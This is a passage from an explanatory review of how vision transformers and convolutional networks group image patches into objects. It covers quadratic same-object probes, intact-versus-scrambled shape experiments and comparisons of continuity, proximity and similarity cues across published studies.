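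Comparing smooth outlines with jagged ones could separate smoothness from connectedness. Both shapes would be filled, closed and connected, with the same colours and nearly the same area, but the jagged outline would turn sharply where it crossed from one patch to the next. Putting the corners on the patch borders would leave a simple piece of edge inside each patch. Grouping should be worse for the jagged shapes if it depends on smooth continuation, and the same for both if it depends only on connected colour or a closed outline. The angle of the turns could increase gradually, as in the experiments that Pelli and colleagues ran with letters.

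Cichy and Pantazis (2015) dealt with similar false edges in a brain research study, *Can visual information encoded in cortical columns be decoded from magnetoencephalography data*, which tested whether recordings of the brain's magnetic fields revealed the orientation of striped patterns. In one experiment they swapped patches between patterns, which created extra edges where the patches met. They covered the patch borders in all the images, including the intact ones, with lines of the background colour.

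One could draw the same thin lines along a blob's patch borders before and after scrambling. Red would then never touch blue across a border, so rotation could not create false edges there. The lines would also cut the intact blob into separate tiles, making it no more connected than the scrambled one. Alignment across the lines would remain a main difference between the two, along with closure in the looser sense of a figure that looks closed despite small gaps. However, the network might respond to the grid of lines itself.

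Small sideways shifts could separate continuity from similarity of orientation. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, trained a convolutional network to detect a path of 12 aligned Gabor elements among 256. They moved the elements of the path up to 8 pixels to either side without rotating them. Neighbouring elements were still about as close together and as similar in orientation, but they no longer lined up. The network's accuracy fell steadily as the shifts grew, and was near chance at 8 pixels, about half the width of an element. This is good evidence that the network relied on alignment rather than a mixture of proximity and similarity. The same method would suit a dashed version of the open curves, with one dash in each patch.

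Drawing the intact images as fragments with gaps between them would remove connectedness from those images too. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) drew the contours of everyday objects as separate short line segments or dots. Only the segments show the contour's direction at each point. The researchers used nine levels of fragmentation, from 12 to 100 per cent of the largest number of fragments that fitted without overlapping.

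One study tested 50 people and more than 1,000 networks, including 257 vision transformers. Both people and networks recognised objects better from segments than from dots, which suggests that local direction helps even when nothing is connected. But the task was to name the object, so the results don't show whether the networks grouped the fragments. A more direct test would place two fragmented curves side by side and train a probe to predict which fragments belong together.

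Closure is harder to isolate. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, studied masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. They hid one section of an irregular contour and made up to 12 more openings elsewhere, without changing anything near the hidden section. The network still filled in the hidden section, and its success did not depend in any simple way on the number of openings. They caution that the test does not isolate closure, because each opening also removes some of the visible contour.

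Instead of adding openings, a builder could draw two long strokes that bend round until their ends almost meet, and compare them with strokes of the same length whose ends stay far apart. Both versions would have the same amount of line and the same number of ends, but the ends would be closer together in the more closed shape. The fairest comparison would therefore leave out patches near the ends and test only pairs of patches at matched distances along the rest of the stroke.

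## Testing for continuity with a same-object probe

To find out whether scrambling makes grouping worse, researchers have to read the grouping out of the network's activations. Tartaglini and Lepori did this with a same-object probe that Li and colleagues designed for photographs. They trained the probe on intact blobs and curves, then compared its accuracy on intact and scrambled images.

### A score for pairs of patches

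The probe takes the activations of two patches, $x$ and $y$, and computes

$$p(x, y) = \sigma(x W y^\top + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are rows of numbers (768 each in a Base-size network), $W$ is a learned square matrix and $b$ is a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the patches belong to the same object. Researchers call the probe quadratic because it multiplies numbers from one activation by numbers from the other. For example, the entry in row 3, column 7 of $W$ is the weight on the product of the third number of $x$ and the seventh number of $y$.

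The matrix has to be symmetric, because if patch 1 belongs to the same object as patch 2, the reverse is also true. Li and colleagues enforced this by learning an unrestricted matrix and averaging it with its transpose.

They also wanted $W$ to have a low rank. A matrix of rank 10 uses only ten combinations of the 768 numbers in each activation. This suits the hypothesis that a small part of each activation indicates which object the patch belongs to, while the rest describes properties such as colour and texture. One version of the probe fixes the rank in advance. The version that Tartaglini and Lepori adopted only encourages a low rank through weight decay, which penalises large entries during training.

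An example with two numbers per activation shows how this works. Suppose the first number measures how much red a patch contains, and the second is positive for patches in the left blob and negative for patches in the right one. A plain red patch in the left blob has the activation (3, 1), a border patch in the same blob has (1, 0.8), and a plain red patch in the right blob has (3, −1). Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0$$

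This matrix is symmetric and has rank 1, since it uses only the second number. The two patches of the left blob score 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.83, so the probe labels them "same object". The two plain red patches score 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.12, so the probe labels them "different object". An ordinary dot product would wrongly score the two red patches higher (8) than the two patches of the left blob (3.8), because it also includes the redness that the red patches share.

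### Why a weighted sum is not enough

A simpler linear probe would give each patch its own score and add the two scores. Suppose patches in the left blob score 1 and patches in the right blob score −1. Two left patches add up to 2, two right patches to −2, and a mixed pair to 0. No threshold can put 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Choosing different scores doesn't help, because the mixed pair always falls halfway between the other two. Multiplying the scores does work, because two patches from the same blob give 1 and a mixed pair gives −1.

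Li and colleagues found that, as expected, the quadratic probe clearly outperformed the linear one in DINOv2-Large from the middle layers onwards. The quadratic probe has far more parameters, so they also tried a diagonal version, which multiplies the first number of $x$ only by the first number of $y$, the second by the second, and so on. This version still outperformed the linear probe, with about as many parameters. The full quadratic probe did better again, which suggests that the information is spread across combinations of numbers. Probes that first assigned each patch to an object or a class and then compared the assignments were less accurate than the full quadratic probe.

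Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They generated images containing 18 of 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, and trained probes to read from DINOv2-Large which combinations were present. Their probes used the summary token, an extra vector that represents the image as a whole. Always answering "absent" would be right 71.9 per cent of the time, so they reported the error reduction, the share of this baseline's errors that a probe removes:

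$$\text{error reduction} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The linear probe removed 37.4 per cent of the errors and the quadratic probe 63.0 per cent. A four-layer neural network with about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe removed 64.4 per cent. The quadratic probe therefore seems to recover most of the information that a much more flexible probe can, at least from the summary token.

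### Results on photographs

Li and colleagues trained their probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined and labelled objects. In each pass through the training images, they picked 64 random patches per image and trained the probe on pairs of these patches. They tested four sizes of DINOv2 and three other Large networks. The supervised network had learned to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, CLIP to match pictures with captions, and MAE, a masked autoencoder, to reconstruct hidden patches.

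The table gives the best accuracy across layers. Always answering "different object" gives an accuracy of 72.6 per cent. The error reduction comes from applying Huang and colleagues' formula to the published accuracies.

| Network | Best accuracy (%) | Points above baseline | Error reduction (%) | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 | 51 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 | 54 | 0.82 |
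| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 | 64 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 | 59 | 0.77 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2 | 11.6 | 42 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9 | 10.3 | 38 | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3 | 3.7 | 14 | 0.13 |

The best probe scores 90.2 per cent but still leaves about a third of the baseline's errors uncorrected. MAE hardly improves on the baseline, and its best layer is near the start of the network, so attention in later layers did not make the objects any easier for the probe to separate.

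These accuracies don't show which cues the networks use, because the cues usually agree in photographs. *Objects as Addresses* tested proximity alone on pairs of patches from objects of the same category in COCO, another large set of labelled photographs. Ranking the pairs by distance put a same-object pair ahead of a different-object pair 79 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A probe could therefore do fairly well on photographs without any information about continuity.

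### Intact and scrambled scores

Tartaglini and Lepori applied the probe to seven Base-size networks. Three of them (DINO, its successor DINOv2, and MAE) were trained without labels or captions. The other four were two versions of CLIP and two supervised ImageNet networks, with patches of 16 or 32 pixels. In the table below, the number after the slash is the patch size.

*Continuity, Similarity and Proximity* trains a separate probe for every layer of each network and tests it, without further training, on new intact images and on both kinds of scrambled image. About half the pairs belong to each class, so always giving the more common answer would score 50.1 per cent.

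| Network | Blobs: intact (%) | Blobs: scrambled (%) | Blobs: gap | Curves: intact (%) | Curves: scrambled (%) | Curves: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO/16 | 91.2 | 85.1 | 6.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 | 10.6 |
| DINOv2/14 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 11.5 | 97.3 | 80.7 | 16.6 |
| MAE/16 | 99.0 | 87.3 | 11.7 | 95.3 | 79.2 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet/16 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 10.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 11.7 |
| ImageNet/32 | 95.5 | 83.6 | 11.9 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 15.6 |
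| CLIP/16 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 10.0 | 89.9 | 80.5 | 9.4 |
| CLIP/32 | 90.4 | 82.8 | 7.6 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 11.2 |

The accuracy gap is positive in all fourteen comparisons, averaging about 10 points for blobs and 13 for curves. The networks were trained on very different tasks, so the effect does not depend on one training method. It also appears for curves, so closure cannot fully explain it.

The gap is larger for curves in every network except CLIP/16. One likely reason is that blobs have plain interior patches, so scrambling affects fewer of their pairs. Scrambled scores are also lower for curves in every network, perhaps because patches on a long, thin stroke can be far apart, which makes proximity a less reliable guide to whether two patches belong to the same object.

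The high intact scores also reduce the concern about patches that contain parts of both objects. If Tartaglini and Lepori had labelled many such patches arbitrarily, no probe could have reached 99.0 per cent. They must have left out most of these patches or labelled them by a rule the probe could learn.

### Why the reported gap is conservative

Each network has two scrambled scores, one for rotated patches and one for shuffled patches. Tartaglini and Lepori subtracted the better of the two, so the table shows only the smaller gap.

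They also took the maximum across layers separately for intact and scrambled images. Suppose intact accuracy peaks at 98 per cent at layer 6, where the probe scores 80 on rotated patches and 84 on shuffled ones, and the best scrambled score at any layer is 86, at layer 3. The reported gap would be 98 − 86 = 12 points, but the gap at layer 6 would be 14 points for shuffled patches and 18 for rotated ones. The published figure therefore cannot exceed the gap at the layer where intact accuracy is highest.

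This makes it unlikely that the gap comes from a lucky choice of layer or scramble. It does not rule out causes that lower accuracy on both scrambles at every layer, such as the false edges between patches.

### How much accuracy survives

DINOv2 scores 48.6 points above the baseline on intact blobs and 37.1 points above it on scrambled blobs, so it keeps about 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy when scrambling removes continuity. Across the seven networks, this figure ranges from 74 to 85 per cent on blobs and from 62 to 76 per cent on curves.

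Tartaglini and Lepori conclude that the networks use continuity in addition to other cues, such as proximity. Proximity could account for much of the accuracy that remains after scrambling. In the earlier example of two square blobs side by side, a simple distance rule was right for 81 per cent of pairs, close to the scores of 81.3 to 87.3 per cent here.

The cues overlap, and the calculation assigns all of the overlap to whichever cue the experimenter leaves in place. It would therefore be a mistake to say that DINOv2 gets three quarters of its grouping from proximity and similarity and one quarter from continuity.

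Suppose there are 100 pairs of patches. Proximity is enough to classify 70 of them, continuity is enough to classify 70, and either cue is enough for 50. Together the cues classify 90 pairs, and guessing gets half of the other 10 right, for an accuracy of 95 per cent. Without continuity, proximity classifies 70 pairs and guessing adds 15, for 85 per cent. Accuracy above chance falls from 45 points to 35, so 78 per cent of it remains. Removing proximity instead would give the same result. This method would therefore credit each cue with 78 per cent of the above-chance accuracy, for a total of 156 per cent.

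The scrambles also leave a few edges joined and damage other cues besides continuity, so neither share corresponds to a single cue.

Comparisons between networks also depend on whether the increase in error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. DINOv2 and ImageNet/32 have almost the same gap on blobs, 11.5 and 11.9 points. But scrambling raises DINOv2's error rate nearly tenfold, from 1.3 to 12.8 per cent, while ImageNet/32's rises less than fourfold, from 4.5 to 16.4 per cent. DINOv2 therefore looks slightly less dependent on continuity than ImageNet/32 in points, but much more dependent as a ratio. The evidence that scrambling hurts every network is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of how much it hurts each one.

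### Unfamiliar images as an alternative explanation

The probe was trained only on intact images. Its accuracy on scrambled images could fall because the network no longer represents which patches belong together, or because the network represents this in a form the probe was not trained to detect.

In the two-number example, the probe used only the second number of each activation. Suppose that in scrambled images the network put the same information into the first number, so that patches in the left object had the activation (1, 0) and patches in the right object had (−1, 0). The old probe would give every pair a score of 0 and perform at chance. A new probe that used the first number would be right every time. The drop in accuracy would come entirely from the probe, because the network would still separate the objects perfectly.

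In a milder version of the problem, scrambling would lower every pair's score by the same amount. Same-object pairs would still score higher than different-object pairs, but many same-object pairs would fall below the threshold. Singal avoided this in a study of photographs by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it would show whether scrambling had changed the ranking of pairs or only shifted their scores.

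The most direct check would be to train a new probe on scrambled images and test it on other scrambled images. If it did no better than the original probe, the missing information would probably be absent from the activations, or at least not available in quadratic form. If it reached 95 per cent for DINOv2 on blobs, about two thirds of the 11.5-point gap would have come from training the original probe only on intact images. Testing the new probe on intact images too would show whether the network encodes grouping the same way in both. Training one probe on an equal mixture of intact and scrambled images would also allow a fair comparison, because it would have been trained on both kinds.

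A probe trained on photographs would be a different check, because neither intact nor scrambled blobs would be in its training data. The intact blobs might still resemble photographs more closely than the scrambled ones.

Tartaglini and Lepori report none of these comparisons. The paper describes only one training procedure, which uses intact images, although an appendix mentions "Scrambled binding probes", which could suggest separate probes for scrambled images.

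Retraining the probe would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because the network itself learned from ordinary images. Patches that don't fit together may disrupt processing unrelated to continuity. This could be tested by checking whether scrambling also makes other information, such as position, harder to read. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates from DINOv2-Large, and the same probes could be run on intact and scrambled blobs. If coordinates stayed equally easy to read while grouping got worse, general disruption would be a weaker explanation.

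Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Shuffling only puts familiar patches and familiar positions into new combinations. Rotated patches often look familiar too, since a quarter turn makes a piece of a blob's top edge resemble a piece of its side edge. The probe still works fairly well on scrambled images, so it can evidently read a good deal of what the network represents there. But activations in later layers depend on the surrounding patches, which scrambling changes, and the size of the unfamiliarity effect remains unknown. The gap is therefore good evidence that the original probe is sensitive to how edges meet, but weaker evidence that the network loses the same amount of information about objects.

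### Why MAE is weakest in one study and among the best in the other

MAE has the lowest accuracy on photographs, only 3.7 points above the baseline. But it has the highest accuracy on intact blobs, at 99.0 per cent, and the second highest on curves, after DINOv2.

The published paper by Li and colleagues reports MAE as the weakest of the three networks, but an earlier version assigned the same three accuracies differently: 84.2 per cent to CLIP, 82.9 to MAE and 76.3 to the supervised network. The abstract that Li and colleagues revised in January 2026 matches the published paper, while the conference's web page still carries an abstract that lists MAE among the successful networks. They gave no reason for the change when they posted the revision. The newer labels are probably right, since an appendix that accompanies the earlier table already describes MAE as staying close to the baseline.

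The explanations changed along with the names. The earlier version argued that reconstructing a hidden patch forces MAE to infer which object the patch belongs to, and that ImageNet labels reward recognising a category without grouping its parts. The published version drops the argument about MAE and suggests that ImageNet labels provide useful information about objects. Both accounts sound reasonable, so a plausible explanation based on the training method is weak evidence of why a network scores well or badly.

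Li and colleagues tested MAE-Large on photographs, while Tartaglini and Lepori tested the smaller MAE-Base on simple shapes. Objects in a photograph vary in colour and texture, overlap one another and have complicated backgrounds, whereas the blobs are identical copies on a plain background. Li and colleagues also enlarged the photographs and cut them into crops for every network except DINOv2, so that all the patch grids would match. A network cannot pass information between separate crops. But CLIP and the supervised network were given similarly prepared images and still did much better than MAE, so the crops are unlikely to fully explain MAE's weaker performance.

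Other studies suggest that photographs alone are not the problem. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, marked two points on each photograph and trained a small neural network to predict from the two patch activations whether the points were on the same object. Distances were similar for same-object and different-object pairs, so proximity gave little help. The two answers were equally common, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Predictions from MAE-Base activations were right on 80.7 per cent of the test trials, compared with 89.0 for DINOv2-Base, 76.5 for DINO, and 70.6 and 72.2 for two supervised networks.

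*Objects as Addresses* also found same-object information in MAE-Base without training a probe. It compared pairs of patches on objects of the same category, with distance and direction matched. On one set of photographs, the attention weights of a selected MAE head ranked same-object pairs above different-object pairs 81 per cent of the time, the best result among eight networks. Ranking the pairs by the similarity between MAE's activations was right only 62 per cent of the time, though this was close to the best result for that measure.

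The other weak result comes from MAE-Large. Singal used a quadratic probe on COCO photographs and obtained an AUC of 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5, compared with 0.85 for a CLIP network of the same size. The test used only one layer and one probe per network. So far, MAE-Base has done well and MAE-Large badly, but size may not be the cause, because the two groups of studies also used different methods.

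One possible cause is that MAE's masking was left on. Li and colleagues list a version of MAE from the Hugging Face library, and MMing (2022), a user of the library's forum, found that its MAE model gave different activations each time for the same image until the masking ratio was set to zero. With masking on, some patches would be missing, and the remaining activations might not line up with the object labels. Li and colleagues do not mention how they set the ratio, and they may well have turned masking off. Their code is public, so other researchers can check this conjecture.

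Another possibility is that MAE's training suits simple shapes especially well. To fill in a hidden patch on the edge of a blob, the network has to work out where the visible edges would continue, which is close to what the continuity test requires. Grouping in photographs may depend more on knowing which differently coloured parts belong to the same object. This would fit MAE's excellent scores on blobs and curves, but it would not explain why MAE-Base does better than DINO on the photographs that Adeli and colleagues used.

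Running MAE-Base and MAE-Large on both sets of images, with the same probe and masking turned off, would separate the effect of model size from the effect of the images. Without that comparison, MAE's 99.0 per cent on blobs is not a reason to expect it to group objects in photographs better than DINOv2.

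## Testing the cues against one another

The accuracy gap between intact and scrambled images shows that continuity contributes to grouping, but it does not show how much continuity matters when colour or distance favours a different grouping. Tartaglini and Lepori say it is an open question how much weight continuity has when other cues are also present, as they are in photographs.

### Removing a cue and opposing it

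An experimenter can remove a cue from the image and measure how much worse the grouping becomes, or keep the cue and oppose it with another that favours a different grouping. These two tests can give very different impressions of the same network.

Suppose two networks score each pair of patches by adding a continuity term and a colour term, and group the pair if the total is positive. In network A, the continuity term is plus or minus 1 and the colour term is plus or minus 5; in network B, these values are swapped. With two identical red blobs, colour contributes the same amount to every pair, so a probe can cancel it by adjusting its constant term. Only continuity then separates the blobs, so scrambling makes both networks fail and their accuracy gaps are equal.

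Suppose one smooth stroke is half red and half green. For two patches from different halves, network A's total is 1 − 5 = −4, so it splits the stroke. Network B's total is 5 − 1 = 4, so it keeps the stroke together. A removal test on identical blobs could not have shown this difference.

### The case for similarity

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argued in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention* that attention groups patches by similarity. In their account, the dot product between a query and a key measures how similar two patches' representations are. Each attention step then moves a patch's vector towards those of similar patches, forming groups with similar vectors. They compared this to relaxation labelling, an older computer vision method that repeatedly adjusts the label at each location to fit the labels around it. A vision transformer makes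 one such adjustment per layer and treats every patch as a neighbour of every other.

Because queries and keys come from different matrices, a high score does not always mean likeness. Mehrani and Tsotsos also tested their claim, using eleven pretrained transformers and images with four rows of simple shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one property, such as hue, lightness, orientation or size. For each channel of an attention module's output, they computed

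$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs for the two groups of shapes. If a channel averages 0.6 for red shapes and 0.2 for blue ones, the index is 0.5. In a standard Base-size network, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer for every property, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer.

These values show that the output differs between the groups, but a channel that responds to red would also score highly, even if no information had passed between the red shapes. Random differences also raise the index, because it can't be negative. Comparing the output with the vectors entering each attention step would show how much of the grouping comes from attention.

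Another of their tests gives more evidence about the relative strength of the cues. They showed the networks grids of 49 items in which one item differed in colour, orientation or size, and checked whether the odd item stood out in the network's internal maps. In the same Base-size network, odd colours stood out more often than odd orientations or sizes, which were mostly detected at chance. Continuity depends on the direction of edges, so if colour differences generally affect activations more than orientation differences do, the network might group regions by colour rather than continuity when the two conflict.

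Li and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the network represents more about objects than similarity or attention can explain. On photographs, their quadratic probe was better at predicting which patches belonged to the same object than simpler probes based on the cosine similarity of two activations, their dot product, or the next layer's own query and key matrices. However, the printed formulas for these simpler probes have a minus sign that would give more similar patches a lower score. This may be a misprint, but if the code has the same sign, the comparison was biased against the similarity-based probes.

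### Similar activations as a cause or a result

The strongest recent evidence for similarity comes from Adeli and colleagues, who compared networks with people on the same photographs. They showed 72 students photographs marked with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. One dot was always at the centre, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away. Each of 255 photographs had four versions (same or different object, near or far), making 1,020 trials, and each student saw only one version of each photograph.

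The students were right 90 per cent of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on the same object, especially when the dots were close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference. The students also took longer when the dots fell on parts with different textures, or when an internal boundary separated them, so similarity seems to help people even when they group correctly without it.

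A small classifier given activations from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was right on 91.9 per cent of trials, compared with about 71 per cent for supervised vision transformers of the same size. Because distances were matched, DINOv3 must have used appearance, edges, knowledge of familiar objects or some mixture of them.

Adeli and colleagues then measured how well plain similarity between activations picked out objects. They calculated the cosine similarity between the patch under the central dot and every other patch, and tested whether patches on the same object scored higher than patches outside it. The better a network did on this measure, the better a readout from its activations predicted people's reaction times. Across nine networks, the rank correlation was 0.95, though several were closely related.

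They then retrained the last layer of supervised networks to match DINOv3's Gram matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of patches, while the networks continued to classify photographs. Accuracy on the two-dot task rose by roughly 8 to 18 points. For the two supervised transformers, the correlation with human reaction times, scaled so that 1 is the limit set by noise in the human data, rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. When the networks instead copied DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image, the correlation did not improve. The improvement therefore came from matching the similarities between patches, not just from training on a better network's output.

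Similarity in the Gestalt sense is a property of the image, so it differs from similarity between activations in the last layer. A cat's white chest and black back look different, but their activations may be alike after twelve layers. Continuity may have made them alike. If so, similarity would be how the network stores the grouping rather than the cue that produced it.

The intervention shows that making activations similar in the right places makes objects easier to read out. It doesn't show which cues DINOv3 used, because the copied similarities already reflect whatever those cues were. Adeli and colleagues also found that similarity matched objects better in deeper layers of DINOv3. This would be expected if the network builds up similarity gradually, but it would happen whichever cue was responsible.

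The identical blobs could be used for a simple test with three plain red patches that look exactly the same, two in the left blob and one in the right, with equal distances between them. If activations in the last layer are more similar within the left blob than between the blobs, neither appearance nor distance can be the reason. Repeating the measurement after scrambling the outline would show whether continuity is the reason. The test would need no trained probe, so it would also avoid the problem of using one trained only on intact images.

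### Replacing the textures

Another way to test how much similarity matters is to change an object's surface while keeping its outline. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) did this with 25 networks to study figure-ground organisation, which means deciding which region of an image is an object and which is background. The researchers trained linear probes to label each patch as "figure" or "ground" in photographs with one main object. They then filled the object and background with random textures or colours and tested the probes again without retraining.

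Many networks did almost as well on the altered photographs as on the ordinary ones. Probes on a Large version of BEiT-3, a network trained on masked images and text, scored 98.1 per cent on the ordinary photographs and 98.6 per cent on the altered ones. The weakest network, a Base-size FlexiViT trained to classify objects, fell from 95.8 to 85.8 per cent. A rule that used only a patch's position scored 79.8 per cent on both sets, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

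The researchers concluded that many networks rely on shape rather than texture. Their results are good evidence against the explanation that the probes recognise surfaces, such as fur or grass, that usually belong to objects or backgrounds, but weaker evidence against similarity as a grouping cue. An object filled with one random texture still has patches that look alike, so a network could group them by likeness and then choose the smaller or more central region. A simple rule that received the true regions and chose between them by area scored 94.4 per cent on the altered photographs, better than several of the networks.

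To address this, the researchers included versions in which a straight line split the object into two parts with different textures. These images do set similarity against shape, because grouping by similarity would separate the two halves. However, the main scores average these versions with the others, and the network could label both halves "figure" without representing them as one object.

The researchers also made images to isolate four cues that affect which region people see as the figure:

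- Surroundedness favours a region that another region encloses.
- Convexity favours a region whose border bulges outwards.
- Parallelism favours a region whose two edges stay the same distance apart.
- Symmetry favours a region whose edges mirror each other.

The table compares probes trained only on photographs with probes trained on each new type of image. The baseline is the best score among the simple rules based on position or area.

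| Cue | Photograph probes: range across networks (%) | Best simple rule (%) | Best probe trained on the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundedness | 78.7–98.6 | 72.1 | 99.9 |
| Convexity | 55.5–73.0 | 55.0 | 97.7 |
| Parallelism | 49.8–65.2 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
| Symmetry | 50.1–56.7 | 52.3 | 81.8 |

Surroundedness had by far the strongest effect, and convexity had a moderate one. Some networks favoured parallel edges, but a simple rule did nearly as well as the best of them. Symmetry had little effect.

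The last column shows that a low score for a transferred probe does not necessarily mean the network lacks the relevant information. The photograph probe for the Large BEiT-3 network scored 50.1 per cent on symmetry, but a probe trained on the symmetry images scored 80.2 per cent with the same network. The network's activations contained information about which region was symmetrical, but the photograph probe did not use it to identify the figure. The same caution applies to the same-object probe's scores on scrambled blobs.

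The four cues do not include continuity, but one of them, surroundedness, is close to closure. Scrambling the blobs destroys closure as well as continuity, so the strong response to enclosed regions makes closure a more serious alternative explanation for the results on blobs, though not for those on open curves.

### Position and the identical cars

Li and colleagues' probe distinguished identical red cars in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, before later layers merged them. Similarity cannot explain this separation. In a simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat, most scores for pairs of patches from different cars were near 0 before layer 12. These scores then gradually rose, and many were close to 1 by the last layer.

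To explain this, Li and colleagues point to their probes for patch coordinates, whose error rose markedly at layer 21, near the end of the network. They propose that the network uses position to separate similar objects, then discards it to make room for information about what the objects are.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. The scores for the two cars start to rise well before layer 21, so the loss of position may add to the confusion without having started it. The network could also be making same-category patches more similar while their positions are still readable.

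Li and colleagues also compared four identical pictures of a car. They subtracted the activation of each patch in one car from the activation of the matching patch in each of the others. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, and they interpreted these as a compact code for object identity. But activations that only recorded each patch's position could produce the same result. If car B is ten patches to the right of car A, every patch in car B is ten patches to the right of its match in car A, so the differences would cluster even if the network had not grouped anything.

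The car example therefore shows that position matters, but it does not show that the network groups by proximity, because grouping by continuity also depends on position. Two arrangements of the same cars would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the cars would be far apart, so that both distance and outlines separated them. In the second, they would be so close that some patches were nearer to the other car than to the far end of their own. A network that grouped by distance would start to group some patches with the wrong car in the second arrangement, while one that followed outlines would not.

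The cars also show that the stronger cue may depend on the layer. In the middle layers, position seems to outweigh the cars' identical appearance, but by the final layer, their shared category outweighs their separate positions. This is compatible with Adeli and colleagues' finding that similarity between activations follows objects more closely in deeper layers, because most patches outside an object belong to the background or to a different type of object, so grouping by category often gives the same result as grouping by object.

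### Continuity across gaps

If continuity is a strong cue, networks should be able to use it even when the pieces of a contour do not touch. Testing with separated pieces also rules out connectedness as an alternative explanation. The evidence on whether networks can do this is mixed and comes mainly from tests of recognition or detection.

Biscione and Bowers (2022) ran an early test of several grouping cues in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, using a method from psychology. An experimenter shows people two patterns that differ only slightly, such as single dots in different places, then adds the same extra dots to both. The added dots don't distinguish the patterns by themselves, so if people tell the patterns apart more quickly, they must be responding to a relation between the dots. In the human experiments that Biscione and Bowers used for comparison, people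 were 0.38 seconds faster when the added dots made the patterns differ in proximity, and 0.36 seconds faster when the difference was in whether the dots formed a straight line.

Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks, four of them based on attention, and measured whether the extra dots increased the distance between each network's activations for the two patterns. Convolutional networks responded to proximity, orientation and straight lines somewhat as people do, but only at the output layer. Most networks showed the effect for only a few sets of more complex line figures. Vision transformers and self-supervised networks resembled people less than convolutional networks did, and no network showed grouping in early or middle layers.

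This seems to contradict the results from the same-object probes, where grouping information is greatest in middle or later layers. One possible reason is that Biscione and Bowers compared all the activations in a layer at once. Suppose two images differ by 10 units because of their appearance, and grouping adds a difference of 2 units in a perpendicular direction. The total distance is $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}$, or about 10.2, an increase of 2 per cent. Grouping would barely change the total distance, but it could still be clearly detected with a probe trained to pick out that direction.

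Doshi and colleagues looked for continuity more directly, in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained a linear classifier on each layer to detect whether a display of striped patches contained a smooth path. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent. The classifiers never exceeded 60 per cent on an untrained network and peaked at about 68 per cent on one trained on ImageNet. The network could learn to detect these paths, reaching 94.3 per cent after all of it was trained on the task, but ordinary training on photographs had made continuity across gaps only slightly easier to read from its layers.

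Doshi and colleagues also trained four networks to recognise objects using convolutional units that each received input from only a small part of the image. Their accuracy on ImageNet was 46 to 54 per cent, not much below that of the ordinary AlexNet. When the researchers then trained the networks to detect paths from the last convolutional layer, accuracy was between 52 and 71 per cent, against 89 per cent for AlexNet. A network can evidently learn to recognise many objects with little ability to follow a contour, so it is risky to assume that a network that is good at recognition relies heavily on continuity.

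A vision transformer has no comparable limit on how much of the image can affect each unit, because every patch can attend to every other from the first layer. Lonnqvist and colleagues included many transformers when they compared objects drawn as short line segments with objects drawn as dots. The study's 50 human participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time. They were right about half the time even when only 35 per cent of the fragments remained.

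Most networks did much worse than people. Those that used their original ImageNet labels were usually close to chance. Fitting a new linear classifier to fragmented images helped, but the average network still did worse than people, even with the largest number of fragments. Without any extra training, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images, did almost as well as people.

Lonnqvist and colleagues defined integration bias as accuracy on segments minus accuracy on dots. Since both kinds of drawing follow the same contours, the difference measures how much local direction improves accuracy beyond position alone. The bias was larger in networks trained on more images (correlation 0.594), and overall accuracy was even more closely related to the amount of training data (correlation 0.814). Architecture mattered much less than training data.

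The result fits the idea that networks learn continuity from large collections of images. However, the segments contain more information about the object than the dots do. A network could, for instance, recognize a bottle by its many vertical edges without joining any of them together. Small sideways shifts like those Doshi and colleagues used would rule this out.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on fragmented images and then tested them on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. The networks relied on shape more than a network that other researchers had trained specifically to rely on it. Networks trained on dots alone did too, so learning from the direction of segments cannot be the whole reason. Cue-conflict images oppose two cues, but the task is again to name an object rather than group its parts.

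### A direct contest

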